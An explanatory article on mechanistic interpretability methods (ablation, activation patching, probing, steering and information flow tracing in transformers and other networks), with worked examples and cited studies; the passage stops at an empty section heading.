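# Circuit analysis, information flow tracing and perturbation studies of neural networks

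## What are the parts of a network, and what counts as evidence about what they do?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers called weights. An automatic training procedure adjusts the weights until the outputs are good. Engineers choose the procedure, but nobody writes down the method the finished network uses to turn an input into an output. Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to recover that method from the network's internals. Perturbation studies change the network's activations (the numbers it computes on a given input, as opposed to its fixed weights) and measure the effect on the output. Information flow tracing follows information from input to output, and circuit analysis isolates a small set of parts that together carry out one behaviour. Most of this work concerns language models, which are networks that take in text and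 predict how it continues.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the field back to the 1980s, when Geoffrey Hinton showed that networks can learn to spread a concept over many units. Two projects in 2020 set its present course. Chris Olah and colleagues described image classifiers as interpretable features connected into "circuits", and Jesse Vig and colleagues studied language models with causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) then extended the circuits approach to the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. By mid-2024 researchers could extract features from models with billions of weights, and since 2025 they have linked such features into graphs that each cover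 a single prompt.

### One sentence in a transformer

Much of the vocabulary is easiest to learn from one example: "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The natural next word is "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) used sentences like this to study GPT-2 small, a 12-layer OpenAI model from 2019, and called the task indirect object identification. Researchers still use the task as a test case, for instance in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026).

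The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Here each word is one token and so is the comma, for a total of fourteen. Mary is at position 2, John is at positions 4 and 10, and the last "to" is at position 14. The model looks up a learned vector for each token and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. It predicts the fifteenth token from the vector at position 14. That vector initially encodes only the word "to" and its position, so the model has to move any other information it needs for the prediction there from earlier in the sentence.

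It arrives by addition. Each layer computes an update for each position and adds it to the vector already there. Elhage and colleagues call the running total the residual stream. If h₀ is the initial set of vectors, layer ℓ performs two steps, one for each of its two blocks:

m = hₗ₋₁ + Attention(hₗ₋₁)

hₗ = m + MLP(m)

The layers communicate only through the residual stream. What an early layer adds stays available to every later layer unless a layer in between subtracts it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some attention heads and neurons do this.

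The attention block moves information between positions. It consists of several attention heads (12 per layer in GPT-2 small) that run in parallel and each add their output to the stream. A head computes a query, a key and a value from the vector at each position. At position 14, it takes the dot product of that position's query with the key of every position up to and including 14, and converts the results into weights that sum to 1. These weights determine how much information comes from each position. The head's output is the weighted sum of the values, multiplied by an output matrix. If the weight on position 2 ("Mary") is 0.9, the head adds to position 14 roughly a linear transformation of the vector at position 2. Researchers then say that the head "attends to" Mary, which means only that the weight is high. The value and output matrices determine what the head copies and in what form.

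The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix to get one number per neuron, then passes each number through a nonlinear function, for example one that sets negative numbers to zero. Each neuron then adds its own fixed output vector, scaled by its activation. Barez and colleagues describe a rough division of labour in which attention routes information, while the MLPs transform features and do much of the factual recall.

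After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the vector at position 14 into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities. Since the final vector is a sum and the unembedding is linear, each logit is also a sum, with one term from the initial vector, one from each head and one from each MLP. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) write out this sum in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. The sum leaves out layer normalisation, which rescales the stream before each block and before the unembedding. Researchers usually treat the scaling factor as a constant for the input at hand.

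The sum also includes only each part's direct contribution. A head in layer 3 changes the input of everything in layers 4 to 12, and may matter mostly for that reason. Even a model with two layers of one head each and no MLPs has four paths from input to output: past both heads, through the first only, through the second only, and through both. Researchers therefore draw the model as a computational graph. Its nodes are components, such as heads, MLPs or single neurons, and its edges carry one component's output to another's input. Because all layers share one stream, every head has an edge to every head in later layers. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and 9,504 such edges, without counting MLPs or distinguishing positions. A circuit is a subgraph that researchers claim is responsible for a particular behaviour. For the Mary sentence, Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit with 26 heads.

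### Measuring the answer

Testing whether a component matters requires a numerical measure of the model's behavior. The usual choice is the logit difference, the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. If the model gives "Mary" a logit of 15.0 and "John" 11.5, the logit difference is 3.5, and softmax makes Mary about 33 times as probable as John (e³·⁵ ≈ 33), whatever the logits of other words. Across 100,000 sentences, Wang and colleagues measured a mean logit difference of 3.56 in GPT-2 small, and the right name had a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The right name's average probability was only 49%, since many other words can follow "gave a drink to". *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* reports a lower accuracy of 79.7%, presumably because its score requires the right name to have a higher logit than every other token.

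The main attraction of the measure is that other words don't affect it. A component that adds 2 to the logits of all names, because the grammar calls for a name, leaves the difference at 3.5. A component that adds 1 to Mary's logit alone raises the difference to 4.5, and would raise it by 1 from any starting point. The effect on a probability depends on the baseline. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that adding 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40.

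They also describe how the logit difference can mislead. For example, a model might favour John on some input, with logits of 11.5 for Mary and 15.0 for John, so that the difference (Mary minus John) is −3.5. An intervention that breaks the model might push both logits to 10. The difference then rises to 0, which looks like half a recovery of the Mary answer, but checking the two logits separately shows that Mary's has fallen.

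Such an input is usually one half of a prompt pair. The clean prompt elicits the behaviour, and the corrupted prompt is an altered version in which the information that the behaviour needs is missing or different. The choice of alteration decides what an experiment can detect. These are some options for the Mary sentence, adapted from the ones that Heimersheim and Nanda list:

| Names in the prompt | Right answer | What differs from the clean prompt |
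|---|---|---|
| Mary and John … John gave (clean) | Mary | |
| Mary and John … Mary gave | John | the answer's name and its place in the sentence |
| John and Mary … Mary gave | John | the answer's name, but not its place |
| Alice and Bob … Bob gave | Alice | the names only |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie gave | none | the names, and the fact that one of them occurs twice |

A component that detects only that a name comes next behaves much the same on all five, so comparing them will not reveal it. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends swapping tokens in this way over the older practice of adding random noise to the input, because swapping keeps the corrupted prompt an ordinary sentence.

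### Why neurons are not enough

Heads and MLP layers are large units, and the obvious smaller unit is the single neuron. An MLP's nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which is a reason to expect individual neurons to be meaningful. Some are, but many others respond strongly to several things that appear unrelated. Olah and colleagues, for example, found a neuron in an image classifier that responded to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. This is called polysemanticity, and it makes "this neuron matters" hard to interpret because it is unclear which of the neuron's meanings mattered.

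The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more properties than its activation vectors have dimensions. A plane can hold only two perpendicular directions, but it can hold three at angles of 120 degrees. If each direction stands for one property, at least two of the three must be spread over both axes, so an axis (a neuron) responds to more than one property. Activating one property also shifts the reading of the other two by −0.5. This interference is tolerable when the properties rarely occur together. In a space with thousands of dimensions, far more directions than dimensions can fit at nearly right angles. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the neurons in the preceding layers outnumber the dimensions of the residual stream by about 100 to 1, which favors sharing dimensions.

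Researchers therefore also study features, which are directions in activation space that represent an interpretable property of the input or the planned output. A feature's strength on a given input is the projection of the activation onto its direction. Researchers usually find these directions by training a second network to learn a sparse feature dictionary from the activations. Describing each property as a direction is an approximation, because some properties form curved or multi-dimensional structures that no single direction captures, according to Barez and colleagues. They also note that polysemantic neurons can arise even when a network has enough neurons to give each property its own.

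### Reading an activation and changing it

Suppose a researcher suspects that an activation encodes which name occurs twice in a sentence. One way to check is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the property from the activation. A linear probe, the common kind, computes Wᵀa + b, where a is the activation and W and b are learned. If the probe does well on new sentences, the property is decodable from the activation. This shows that the two are correlated, but the model's later layers may never use that information.

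In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) found a clear case of this in BERT, a 2018 language model from Google. From BERT's final vectors, a linear probe could tell whether a word began a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, against 59.3% for always guessing the more common answer. They then erased this property by training a probe, removing the directions it relied on, and repeating the process on what remained until no probe did noticeably better than guessing. Removing these 36 directions did not hurt BERT's word predictions, which were right 94.2% of the time, compared with 94.0% before. The same procedure applied to parts of speech (noun, verb and so on), which a probe could also read well, cut the accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, while removing the same number of random directions cut it only to 89.7%.

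This result is limited because BERT's input in that test included the words it was predicting. When Elazar and colleagues hid those words, erasing phrase starts lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, slightly more than the 0.3 points from erasing random directions. They also intervened at the last stage, so, as they suggest, earlier layers may well have used phrase boundaries already.

Newer models show similar gaps. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truthfulness probe in Gemma-2-9B, a 2024 Google model. They ranked features in two ways, by alignment with the probe and by how sensitive the model's True/False answer was to them. The top 200 features in each ranking shared only 22. Removing features that ranked high in both flipped 13% to 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for features that ranked high only by probe alignment and 1% for random features.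 On held-out statements the gap was smaller (12% against 8.5%), so the probe-only features do seem to affect the answers here, but weakly.

A probe can succeed even on an untrained network. Liang, Cheng and Wajid (2026), in *Decodable but Not Actionable*, gave eight language models textual descriptions of technical drawings and probed for whether each drawing was under-, well- or over-constrained. The probes scored 0.72 to 0.74 on a scale up to 1, but they also scored 0.68 to 0.69 on copies of the models with random weights. The answer could largely be recovered from the input, and even untrained layers pass much of the input along. Training clearly improved the probes for relations between pairs of lines or circles, which scored 0.68 to 0.73, though the models' own answers to the same questions scored between 0.03 and 0.34.

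A failed probe is also inconclusive. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that an activation may contain the information in a form that a linear probe cannot extract, and that a more powerful probe may learn the task instead of finding the answer in the activation.

What the probe lacks is an intervention. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, reserve the term "causal" for methods that set some part of the model or its input to a value it would not otherwise have had, and then compare. For a component V with natural value v on input x, a replacement value v′ and a measure m such as the logit difference, the effect that passes through the component is

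IE = m(V = v | x) − m(do(V = v′) | x)

where "do" marks a value that the experimenter imposes. If the logit difference on the Mary sentence is 3.5, and drops to 1.5 when one head receives the activation it has on the corrupted prompt, the effect is 2.0. A direction found by a probe can face the same kind of test. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) calls a probe "intervention-faithful" to the extent that shifting the property along the probe's direction changes the output in the way the true relationship predicts, which asks for more than just some change.

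A perturbation study uses interventions to find out whether a part matters. The drop of 2.0 shows that the head matters on these sentences and for this replacement value, but it does not show what the head supplied or which later components used it. Information flow tracing is used to find where information travels, for example whether the repetition of "John" reaches position 14 through that head or by another route. Circuit analysis aims to identify the set of parts that together carry out the behaviour. A claim about such a set can be false even if every head in it matters, because the model may also depend on heads outside it.

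## What does removing, replacing or amplifying an activation show?

The formula for the indirect effect does not specify the replacement value v′. In an ablation, researchers choose an uninformative value to find out how the model performs without a component. In activation patching, they copy the component's value from a run on another prompt to find out what it contributes to a particular answer. In steering, they keep the natural value and add a multiple of a chosen direction to it. All three methods change activations partway through a run and let the later layers compute as usual, but their results support different conclusions.

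### What to put in place of a removed activation

A component only adds its output to the residual stream, so setting that output to zero removes it. But training adjusted the later layers to a stream that always included that output.

Suppose a head outputs 6 if the first name in the sentence is the right answer and 4 if the second name is. A later component subtracts 5, then favours the first name if the result is positive and the second if it is negative. On ordinary sentences the result is always 1 or −1. Replacing the head's output with 0 makes the result −5, so the model favours the second name on every sentence, five times as strongly as it normally favours either name. Replacing it with 5, the average output when both cases are equally common, makes the result 0, so the model favours neither name. Replacing it with the output from a randomly chosen sentence gives the usual 1 or −1,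 but the sign is wrong half the time.

Each of these replacements removes the information about which name is right. Any difference in damage comes from what the replacement puts in.

| Ablation | Replacement value | What it removes | What it leaves or adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | the whole output, including any constant part | a value that later layers may never have met |
| Mean | average over a set of reference inputs | whatever varies between those inputs | whatever those inputs share |
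| Resample | the activation from a random input | information about the present input | a natural value with information about the wrong input |
| Counterfactual | the activation from a matched, altered prompt | only what the alteration changed | everything the two prompts share |
| Optimal | the constant that does the least damage | whatever varies between inputs | the constant that later layers tolerate best |

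Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement can reduce a model's performance. Deletion is the loss of information about the input. Spoofing is the insertion of false information, so that the model processes the input as if it were a different one, or in a way it never processed any training input. In the example, writing 5 only deletes information, while writing 0 or the random value also spoofs. To find out how much a component's information contributes to the model's performance, a researcher needs to measure the effect of deletion alone.

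Li and Janson's method, optimal ablation, replaces an activation with the constant a* that minimises the average loss between the ablated model's predictions and the full model's. No other replacement that is independent of the input can do less damage. The expected damage from a randomly drawn value is the average of the damage each possible value would do as a constant, so it cannot be lower than the damage from the best constant. Since a* also carries no information about the individual input, Li and Janson attribute any damage beyond that of a* to spoofing.

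Li and Janson ablated the attention heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small, one at a time, on the indirect object task. For the median component, optimal ablation did 33.0% as much damage as mean ablation, 17.7% as much as resample ablation and 11.1% as much as zero ablation. On their account, most of the damage measured by the older methods therefore doesn't reflect the value of the lost information. The choice of method also changes how the components rank. The ranking from optimal ablation had a correlation of 0.907 with the ranking from counterfactual ablation, which Li and Janson treat as the best of the earlier measures, while the ranking from zero ablation had a correlation of 0.590. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found that a circuit had to include more components to keep performing well under zero ablation. The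 paper attributes this to the fact that zeroing an irrelevant component can disturb relevant ones in later layers.

Optimal ablation has no formula for the constant a*, so researchers have to find it by gradient descent, and some spoofing may remain if every possible value conveys information to the later layers. The constant is also fitted to the task's inputs and can retain whatever they have in common. For example, a head that raises the logits of all names may still do so after a mean or optimal ablation over Mary sentences, because the next word in each sentence should be a name. Counterfactual ablation needs no fitting, but it requires matched prompts, which are easy to write for toy tasks and may be impossible to write for more general behaviours. Its replacement value also depends on the input, so it can supply some of the information that the model needs.

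### A control of equal size

Replacing an activation with even a well-chosen constant changes the residual stream, and some places in a network may be sensitive to any change of that size. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, tested this in an image classifier that combines attention blocks with Mamba blocks, which scan the image patches in sequence and carry a running state. Replacing a block's output x with its mean x̄ adds the perturbation Δ = x̄ − x to the stream. For each block, they also tested a control perturbation with the same numbers in shuffled order. If Δ were (3, −1, 0), the control might be (0, 3, −1), which has the same length and enters at the same place but is unrelated to what the block computed. They call the extra damage from the real ablation the content effect.

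The smallest version of the model classifies 82.19% of 50,000 test images correctly. Its most important block by the usual standard is L2B4, the first attention block of its stage, because mean ablation there lowers accuracy by 1.13 percentage points, more than at any other block. The shuffled perturbations lower accuracy by 1.29 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.08 over ten shuffles. The drop from mean ablation is therefore no evidence that the block's content matters. L2B4 receives the largest perturbation of any block relative to the stream, and it sits among the attention blocks, where the stream is more sensitive than at the Mamba blocks. For example, perturbations of about equal relative size lower accuracy by 0.58 points at another attention block and by 0.08 points at a Mamba block.

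The same held across the whole model, where the content effect averaged −0.016 points over the 12 blocks (90% interval −0.044 to +0.016). Ablation did significantly more damage than shuffling in only one block (0.23 versus 0.04 points).

To check that the test can detect content, Kousar and Zia ran it on two image classifiers without Mamba blocks, DeiT-Small and Swin-T, where the real ablation was worse than the control by up to 4.2 and 1.0 points. This comparison makes the argument look somewhat stronger than it is, because ablating a block in MambaVision does little damage to begin with (0.34 points on average, against 2.10 and 1.66). If ablating a block does only 0.1 points of damage, its content effect can hardly be 1 point. Relative to the damage, the content effects in MambaVision's smallest version were about as large as in Swin-T (0.20 against 0.24, on a scale where 0 means that the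 controls reproduce all of the damage) and far below DeiT-Small's 0.91.

The shuffled control can also be misleading. In DeiT-Small's first layer, the shuffled perturbation caused a loss of 10.1 points and the real one a loss of 1.4, probably because shuffling can move large values into channels that are normally small. A second control avoids this problem by keeping every number in its channel and flipping the signs of a random selection. In MambaVision, it gave nearly the same average as shuffling (−0.005 points).

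The attention blocks compute something useful, but ablating them one at a time hides this because their effects interact. Removing all six at once caused a drop of 20.6 points, about seven times the sum of their separate effects, while controls that applied the same shuffle to every block in a stage caused a drop of 7.8 points.

Mean and resample ablation also differ in perturbation size. If activations vary around their mean with variance σ², replacing one with the mean moves it by σ on average (root mean square). Replacing it with another sample moves it by √2 σ, since both samples vary. In MambaVision, resampling did significantly more damage than mean ablation in seven of the 12 blocks and significantly less in none. In Li and Janson's figures for GPT-2 small, resampling also did more damage, though spoofing would explain that too.

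Kousar and Zia limit their claims to MambaVision, and their control matches only the size and place of a perturbation. If later layers happen to be unusually sensitive to a direction, the test would still mistake that sensitivity for content. But the control requires only one extra run per shuffle, and without it an ablation score cannot distinguish the importance of a component from the network's sensitivity to any perturbation at that location.

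### The Donkey Kong transistor

Even if an ablation passes every control and shows that losing a component's information stops a behaviour, it may reveal little about the component's function. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, demonstrated this on a chip that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and (in a nearly identical version) the Atari video game system. They applied common neuroscience methods to a simulation that reproduces the chip's 3,510 transistors and their connections accurately enough to run commercial games.

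For the lesion study, they disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether the chip could still boot each of three games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games from booting. Disabling any one of the remaining 385 stopped only one or two of the games. By the logic of a lesion study, a transistor needed only for Donkey Kong among the games tested is a "Donkey Kong transistor".

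Jonas and Kording call this conclusion "grossly misleading". The transistors implement simple functions, such as parts of an adder, and no transistor is specialised for a game. A lesion can stop a single game because only that game's code needs the damaged operation to boot. Testing a fourth game would probably change the set of "specific" transistors. The 1,565 transistors whose lesions were harmless may still be essential to a program that nobody ran.

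The same error is easy to make with a language model. If ablating a head ruins the Mary sentences and leaves arithmetic intact, the head may perform some general operation, such as copying an earlier word, that the arithmetic prompts don't require. The result therefore doesn't show that the head is specific to indirect objects. Heimersheim and Nanda give a related warning that patching experiments support no claims about behaviour outside the prompts they use.

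In *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, philosophers Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner accept that lesions are hard to interpret when a system spreads information over many parts, and cite the microprocessor study on the point. But they argue that researchers have far more control over artificial networks than lesioning uses. Researchers can form a hypothesis about what a representation means, edit it, and check whether the behaviour changes as predicted. In one of their examples, a model receives the prompt "The capital of Germany is", but one component's activation is replaced with the one it had on "The capital of France is". If the output changes from "Berlin" to "Paris", a specific error that damage alone would be unlikely to cause, the component carries information that determines which capital the model names.

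The reply is a good one, although limited access was not the problem in the microprocessor study. Jonas and Kording could manipulate every transistor in a deterministic simulation. Their experiment was weak because they removed transistors completely and measured only a coarse outcome, such as whether a game boots. They suggest that lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single mathematical operation. Activation patching brings a language model closer to that situation, because it uses two prompts that can differ in only one respect.

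### Activation patching in two directions

The procedure takes three runs:

1. Run the model on one prompt (the source) and save its activations.
2. Run it on the other prompt (the destination) and record the output.
3. Run it on the destination prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with the saved one. Everything downstream recomputes from the altered value. Measure how far the output has moved.

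Researchers usually repeat the patched run for every component of interest. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching coarse units first, such as the whole residual stream at one layer and position, and then patching individual heads or neurons where the coarse patches have an effect.

A patch changes only what differs between the source and destination prompts. If the destination is "The Colosseum is in", patching from a prompt about the Louvre locates the parts that handle the landmark. Patching from an Italian prompt about the Colosseum locates the parts that represent the prompt's language, and may leave the parts that recall the fact unchanged. Ablation cannot separate the two, because it removes everything a component carries at once.

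Either prompt of a pair can serve as the source. Let x be the clean prompt, on which the component V has the value v, and let x′ be the corrupted prompt, on which it has the value v′. Noising patches the corrupted value into the clean run, and denoising patches the clean value into the corrupted run:

noising effect = m(V = v | x) − m(do(V = v′) | x)

denoising effect = m(do(V = v) | x′) − m(V = v′ | x′)

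The first formula is the indirect effect defined earlier, with v′ taken from the corrupted prompt. To compare effects across prompts, researchers often divide both formulas by the difference between the outputs of the two unpatched runs, so that 0 means no change and 1 means the patch moved the output all the way to its value in the other run.

For example, the logit difference (Mary minus John) might be 3.5 on the clean sentence and −3.5 on a version with the two roles swapped, a gap of 7. If noising a head lowers the difference from 3.5 to 1.5, its normalised noising effect is 2 ÷ 7, or about 0.29. If denoising the same head raises the difference from −3.5 to −0.7, its normalised denoising effect is 2.8 ÷ 7, or 0.40. The two effects can differ even though they are measured on the same head with the same prompts.

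### Why the directions can disagree

A small example adapted from Heimersheim and Nanda shows that the disagreement can be total. Two components, A and B, both equal 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The output is either A OR B, which is 1 if at least one of them is 1, or A AND B, which is 1 only if both are.

| Experiment | Values of A and B | Output with OR | Output with AND |
|---|---|---|---|
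| Clean run | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Noise A | 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Noise both | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted run | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Denoise A | 1, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Denoise both | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |

With OR, noising A has an effect of 1 − 1 = 0, because B alone keeps the output at 1. Denoising A has an effect of 1 − 0 = 1, because one active component is enough. With AND, noising A has an effect of 1 − 0 = 1, while denoising it has an effect of 0 − 0 = 0, since B is still corrupted. The effects are the same for B. A researcher who only noised an OR, or only denoised an AND, would conclude that neither component matters. If the output were instead the average of A and B, noising or denoising either component alone would have an effect of 0.5.

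Noising therefore tests whether a component's clean value is necessary to maintain the behaviour when all other components start from their clean values. Denoising tests whether that value is sufficient to restore the behaviour when the others start from corrupted values. Neither result implies the other, and both depend on the rest of the network. A large denoising effect with a small noising effect suggests redundancy, as in an OR gate, while the opposite pattern suggests that several parts must work together, as in an AND gate. Redundant heads in real models behave somewhat like an OR gate, as does self-repair, in which later components compensate for an ablated one. A head that depends on the output of an earlier head behaves more like an AND gate.

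Evidence that a component is sufficient is particularly easy to overinterpret. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron responds to the combination of both words by raising the logit of "Prize". The corrupted prompts consist of random words. Denoising the neuron restores the answer completely, while denoising the head does nothing, because the word "Peace" is still missing. The neuron still depends on the head, because its clean activation already reflects the information the head copied, and patching it in restores the effect of that information too. Noising identifies more of the circuit here, since corrupting either word, the head or the neuron breaks the completion.

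An AND-like pattern may also explain a result on factual recall in GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model from 2019. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda denoised a window of neighbouring MLP layers together and compared the joint effect with the sum of the layers' separate effects. At its peak, the joint effect was 1.40 to 1.75 times the sum, depending on the window's size. They suggest that the layers may jointly perform a step that none can perform alone, or that patching the whole window blocks corrupted information that would otherwise enter between the patched layers. Under either explanation, the peak is a property of the whole window and only weak evidence about the layer at its centre.

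### How the corruption and the metric change the result

Zhang and Nanda also repeated published patching experiments with a different corruption or metric and found that the list of important components often changed. They compared two ways of corrupting the input: swapping a key token for a similar one, and adding random noise to the token's vector. In GPT-2 XL, the noise method had suggested that middle MLP layers are mainly responsible for recalling facts, with a clear peak around layer 16. With token swaps on 145 pairs of factual prompts, the peak was a fifth to a half as high. But on some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, a 2021 model with 6 billion parameters, token swaps produced the sharper peak.

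In the indirect object task, adding noise appears to damage the model's mechanism as well as remove information. GPT-2 small has three heads that copy a name to the answer, and on clean sentences they put an average attention weight of 0.58 on the right name. Swapping the second "John" for "Mary" makes John the right answer, and the heads attend to John instead. Adding noise to the second "John" splits their attention between the two names, with weights of 0.26 and 0.21. Zhang and Nanda then restored the clean values of four earlier heads that normally direct the copying heads. This recovered the whole logit difference after a token swap (1.04 on the normalised scale), but about half after noise (0.49). Too little noise is also a problem, because the model may still give the right answer slightly below the usual noise level, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out.

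Even with token swaps, the choice of token matters. When Zhang and Nanda swapped the second "John" for "Mary", patching detected only one of the three copying heads. Nearly every variant of the method detected all three when they instead replaced the first "John" and "Mary" with random names. They explain that swapping the second "John" leaves both names in place and changes which one is right, so patching mainly traces how the model chooses between them. Random names change the names themselves, so patching detects the heads that carry them.

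Probabilities cannot fall below zero, so using them as the metric can hide heads that lower the right answer's score. GPT-2 small has two heads that lower the logit of the right name, and patching their clean activations into a corrupted run should lower that name's score. But after the token swap, the model gives the name a probability of only 0.03, so no patch can lower it by more than that. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average over all heads. The average was 0.003 and the standard deviation was 0.015, so the lower threshold was −0.027. One of the two heads scored −0.022 and was missed. When they replaced all three names at random, the probability fell to 0.0005, and they missed both heads. The logit difference has no such floor, and with it they detected both heads in each case.

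The choice of metric can also change where a computation appears to happen. Zhang and Nanda used token swaps in GPT-2 XL to compare the total effect at the last token of a subject, such as "The Eiffel Tower", with the effect at its middle tokens. The effect at the last token was 4.33 times as large when they measured probabilities, but only 1.22 times as large when they measured logit differences.

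These experiments date from 2023, involve models of up to 6 billion parameters and test only denoising. But the point about metrics has also held up in MambaVision, a very different model. Kousar and Zia found one block where the real ablation reduced accuracy more than the shuffled control did, but reduced the log-probability of the correct class less. Many of their interventions changed the model's confidence but not its ranking of the classes, which no single metric would have shown.

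Results also depend on how the prompts differ. When searching for components, Heimersheim and Nanda prefer pairs of prompts that differ in one narrow respect, which helps identify what each component tracks. These pairs also raise the usually low sensitivity of denoising and reduce the usually high sensitivity of noising. To confirm a finished circuit, they recommend varying everything the circuit supposedly handles, noising all components outside it and checking that the behaviour persists.

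### Steering and the dose-response curve

Patching an entire head replaces everything it carries. If a property corresponds to one direction in activation space, researchers can change that property and leave the rest alone. Let h be an activation and u a direction of length 1, so that the feature's strength is the dot product s = h·u. Steering replaces h with

h′ = h + αu

where α is the dose. Several interventions are special cases of this formula. Choosing α = −s removes the feature, and α = (c − 1)s multiplies its strength by c. Choosing α = s₂ − s, where s₂ is the feature's strength on another prompt, patches that single direction, a method that Ferrando and colleagues describe as subspace activation patching.

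An ablation or a patch tests one value of α. A dose-response curve plots the output measure over a range of values, which can reveal effects that a single value misses. Suppose a downstream neuron adds max(0, s − 2) to the logit difference. On a prompt where s = 1, the neuron outputs 0, and removing the feature changes nothing, so the feature looks irrelevant under ablation. Adding 1 to s still changes nothing, but adding 2 raises the logit difference by 1, and adding 3 raises it by 2. Because the curve is flat up to a threshold, its slope at α = 0 is zero. Gradient approximations to patching use this slope in place of full patched runs, so they would also miss the effect.

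What the curve shows depends on the feature's natural range. If s regularly reaches 4 on ordinary text, the neuron explains something about the model's normal behaviour. If s never exceeds 1.5, the curve shows only how the model would respond to an activation that natural inputs never produce. Strong steering can also break the model, so researchers need to check the two logits separately here too. As with ablation, the control is to steer along random directions with the same α, which shows how much of the effect any change of that size would produce.

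Shifting an activation in the opposite direction provides another check, because many kinds of damage worsen performance whichever way the activation shifts. Millière and Buckner describe such an experiment on BERT by Ravfogel and colleagues (2021). It used sentences like "The pilot that the guards like laughs", in which "laughs" must agree with "pilot" although "guards" is closer. Ravfogel and colleagues trained probes to detect whether a word lies inside the relative clause ("that the guards like"), then shifted BERT's representation of the hidden verb along the probes' directions, once toward "inside the clause" and once toward "outside". If BERT uses clause boundaries to choose the verb form, the first shift should produce more agreement errors and the second fewer. An improvement in one direction is hard to explain as damage, so this test is stricter than erasing the clause information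 and counting the errors.

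## How can the route of information through a network be traced?

An ablation or a patch can show that a component matters without showing which routes its information takes. Much of the research on these routes concerns factual recall, in which a model completes a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle". GPT-2 and GPT-J split this prompt into nine tokens, because "Needle" becomes "Need" and "le". The name is complete only at position 4 ("le"), while the model predicts the next word from position 9 ("of"). At some point the model has to retrieve the city, and information about the Space Needle has to move from position 4 to position 9.

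### Watching without intervening

Only attention moves information between positions, so a route can be traced from the attention weights and the vectors they multiply. For each token, a head adds the attention weight times a transformed vector, so the token's contribution depends on the vector's length as well as the weight. Suppose a head at "of" puts a weight of 0.9 on "The" and 0.1 on "le", and the transformed vectors have lengths 0.1 and 5. The contributions then have lengths 0.09 and 0.5, so "le" contributes more despite its smaller weight. Ferrando and colleagues describe measures that account for this, using either the length of the weighted vector or its distance from the head's output.

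Attention weights also describe one layer at a time. Attention rollout, which Samira Abnar and Willem Zuidema introduced in 2020, combines the layers. It averages the heads of each layer into a matrix A, whose entry in row i and column j is the weight that position i puts on position j. Each position also keeps its own vector, so rollout mixes A equally with the identity matrix I and multiplies the results:

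Ã = ½A + ½I

R = Ã_L … Ã₂Ã₁

For example, if "le" puts a weight of 0.6 on "Space" in layer 1, and "of" puts 0.4 on "le" in layer 2, this path adds 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 to the entry of R that links "of" to "Space". The full entry is the sum over all such paths. The calculation treats the attention output as equal in importance to the stream it joins, gives every head the same influence and leaves out the MLPs. Ferrando and colleagues note that other researchers have criticised such simplifications. Even an accurate total would measure only how much of the vector at "of" comes from "Space", not what content was passed on.

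The logit lens decodes the vector at an intermediate layer by applying the unembedding matrix to it as if it were the final vector, which gives a ranking of the vocabulary. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, used the lens on the last token of "Iron Man" at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL. The highest-ranked tokens included "Marvel", "Avenger", "armor" and "Stark", although none of them was in the input. However, training fits the unembedding matrix to the final layer, and earlier layers may represent the same property along other directions, which the lens cannot decode. Geva and colleagues accept that the lens is only an approximation, especially in early layers. Like a probe, it also cannot show whether later layers use the information it decodes.

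Direct logit attribution measures what each component adds to the answer. Because each logit is a sum over components, a component with output o at the last position adds

o · (u_Seattle − u_Boston)

to the logit difference between "Seattle" and "Boston", where u is the unembedding vector of a token and the normalisation factor stays fixed. The attribution is exact for direct contributions, but it can assign no credit at all to the component that retrieved the fact. An MLP layer at position 4 writes only to the stream at position 4. Its output can reach "of" only through a later attention head, so its direct contribution is zero and the head that moves the information gets the credit.

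### A graph from one forward pass

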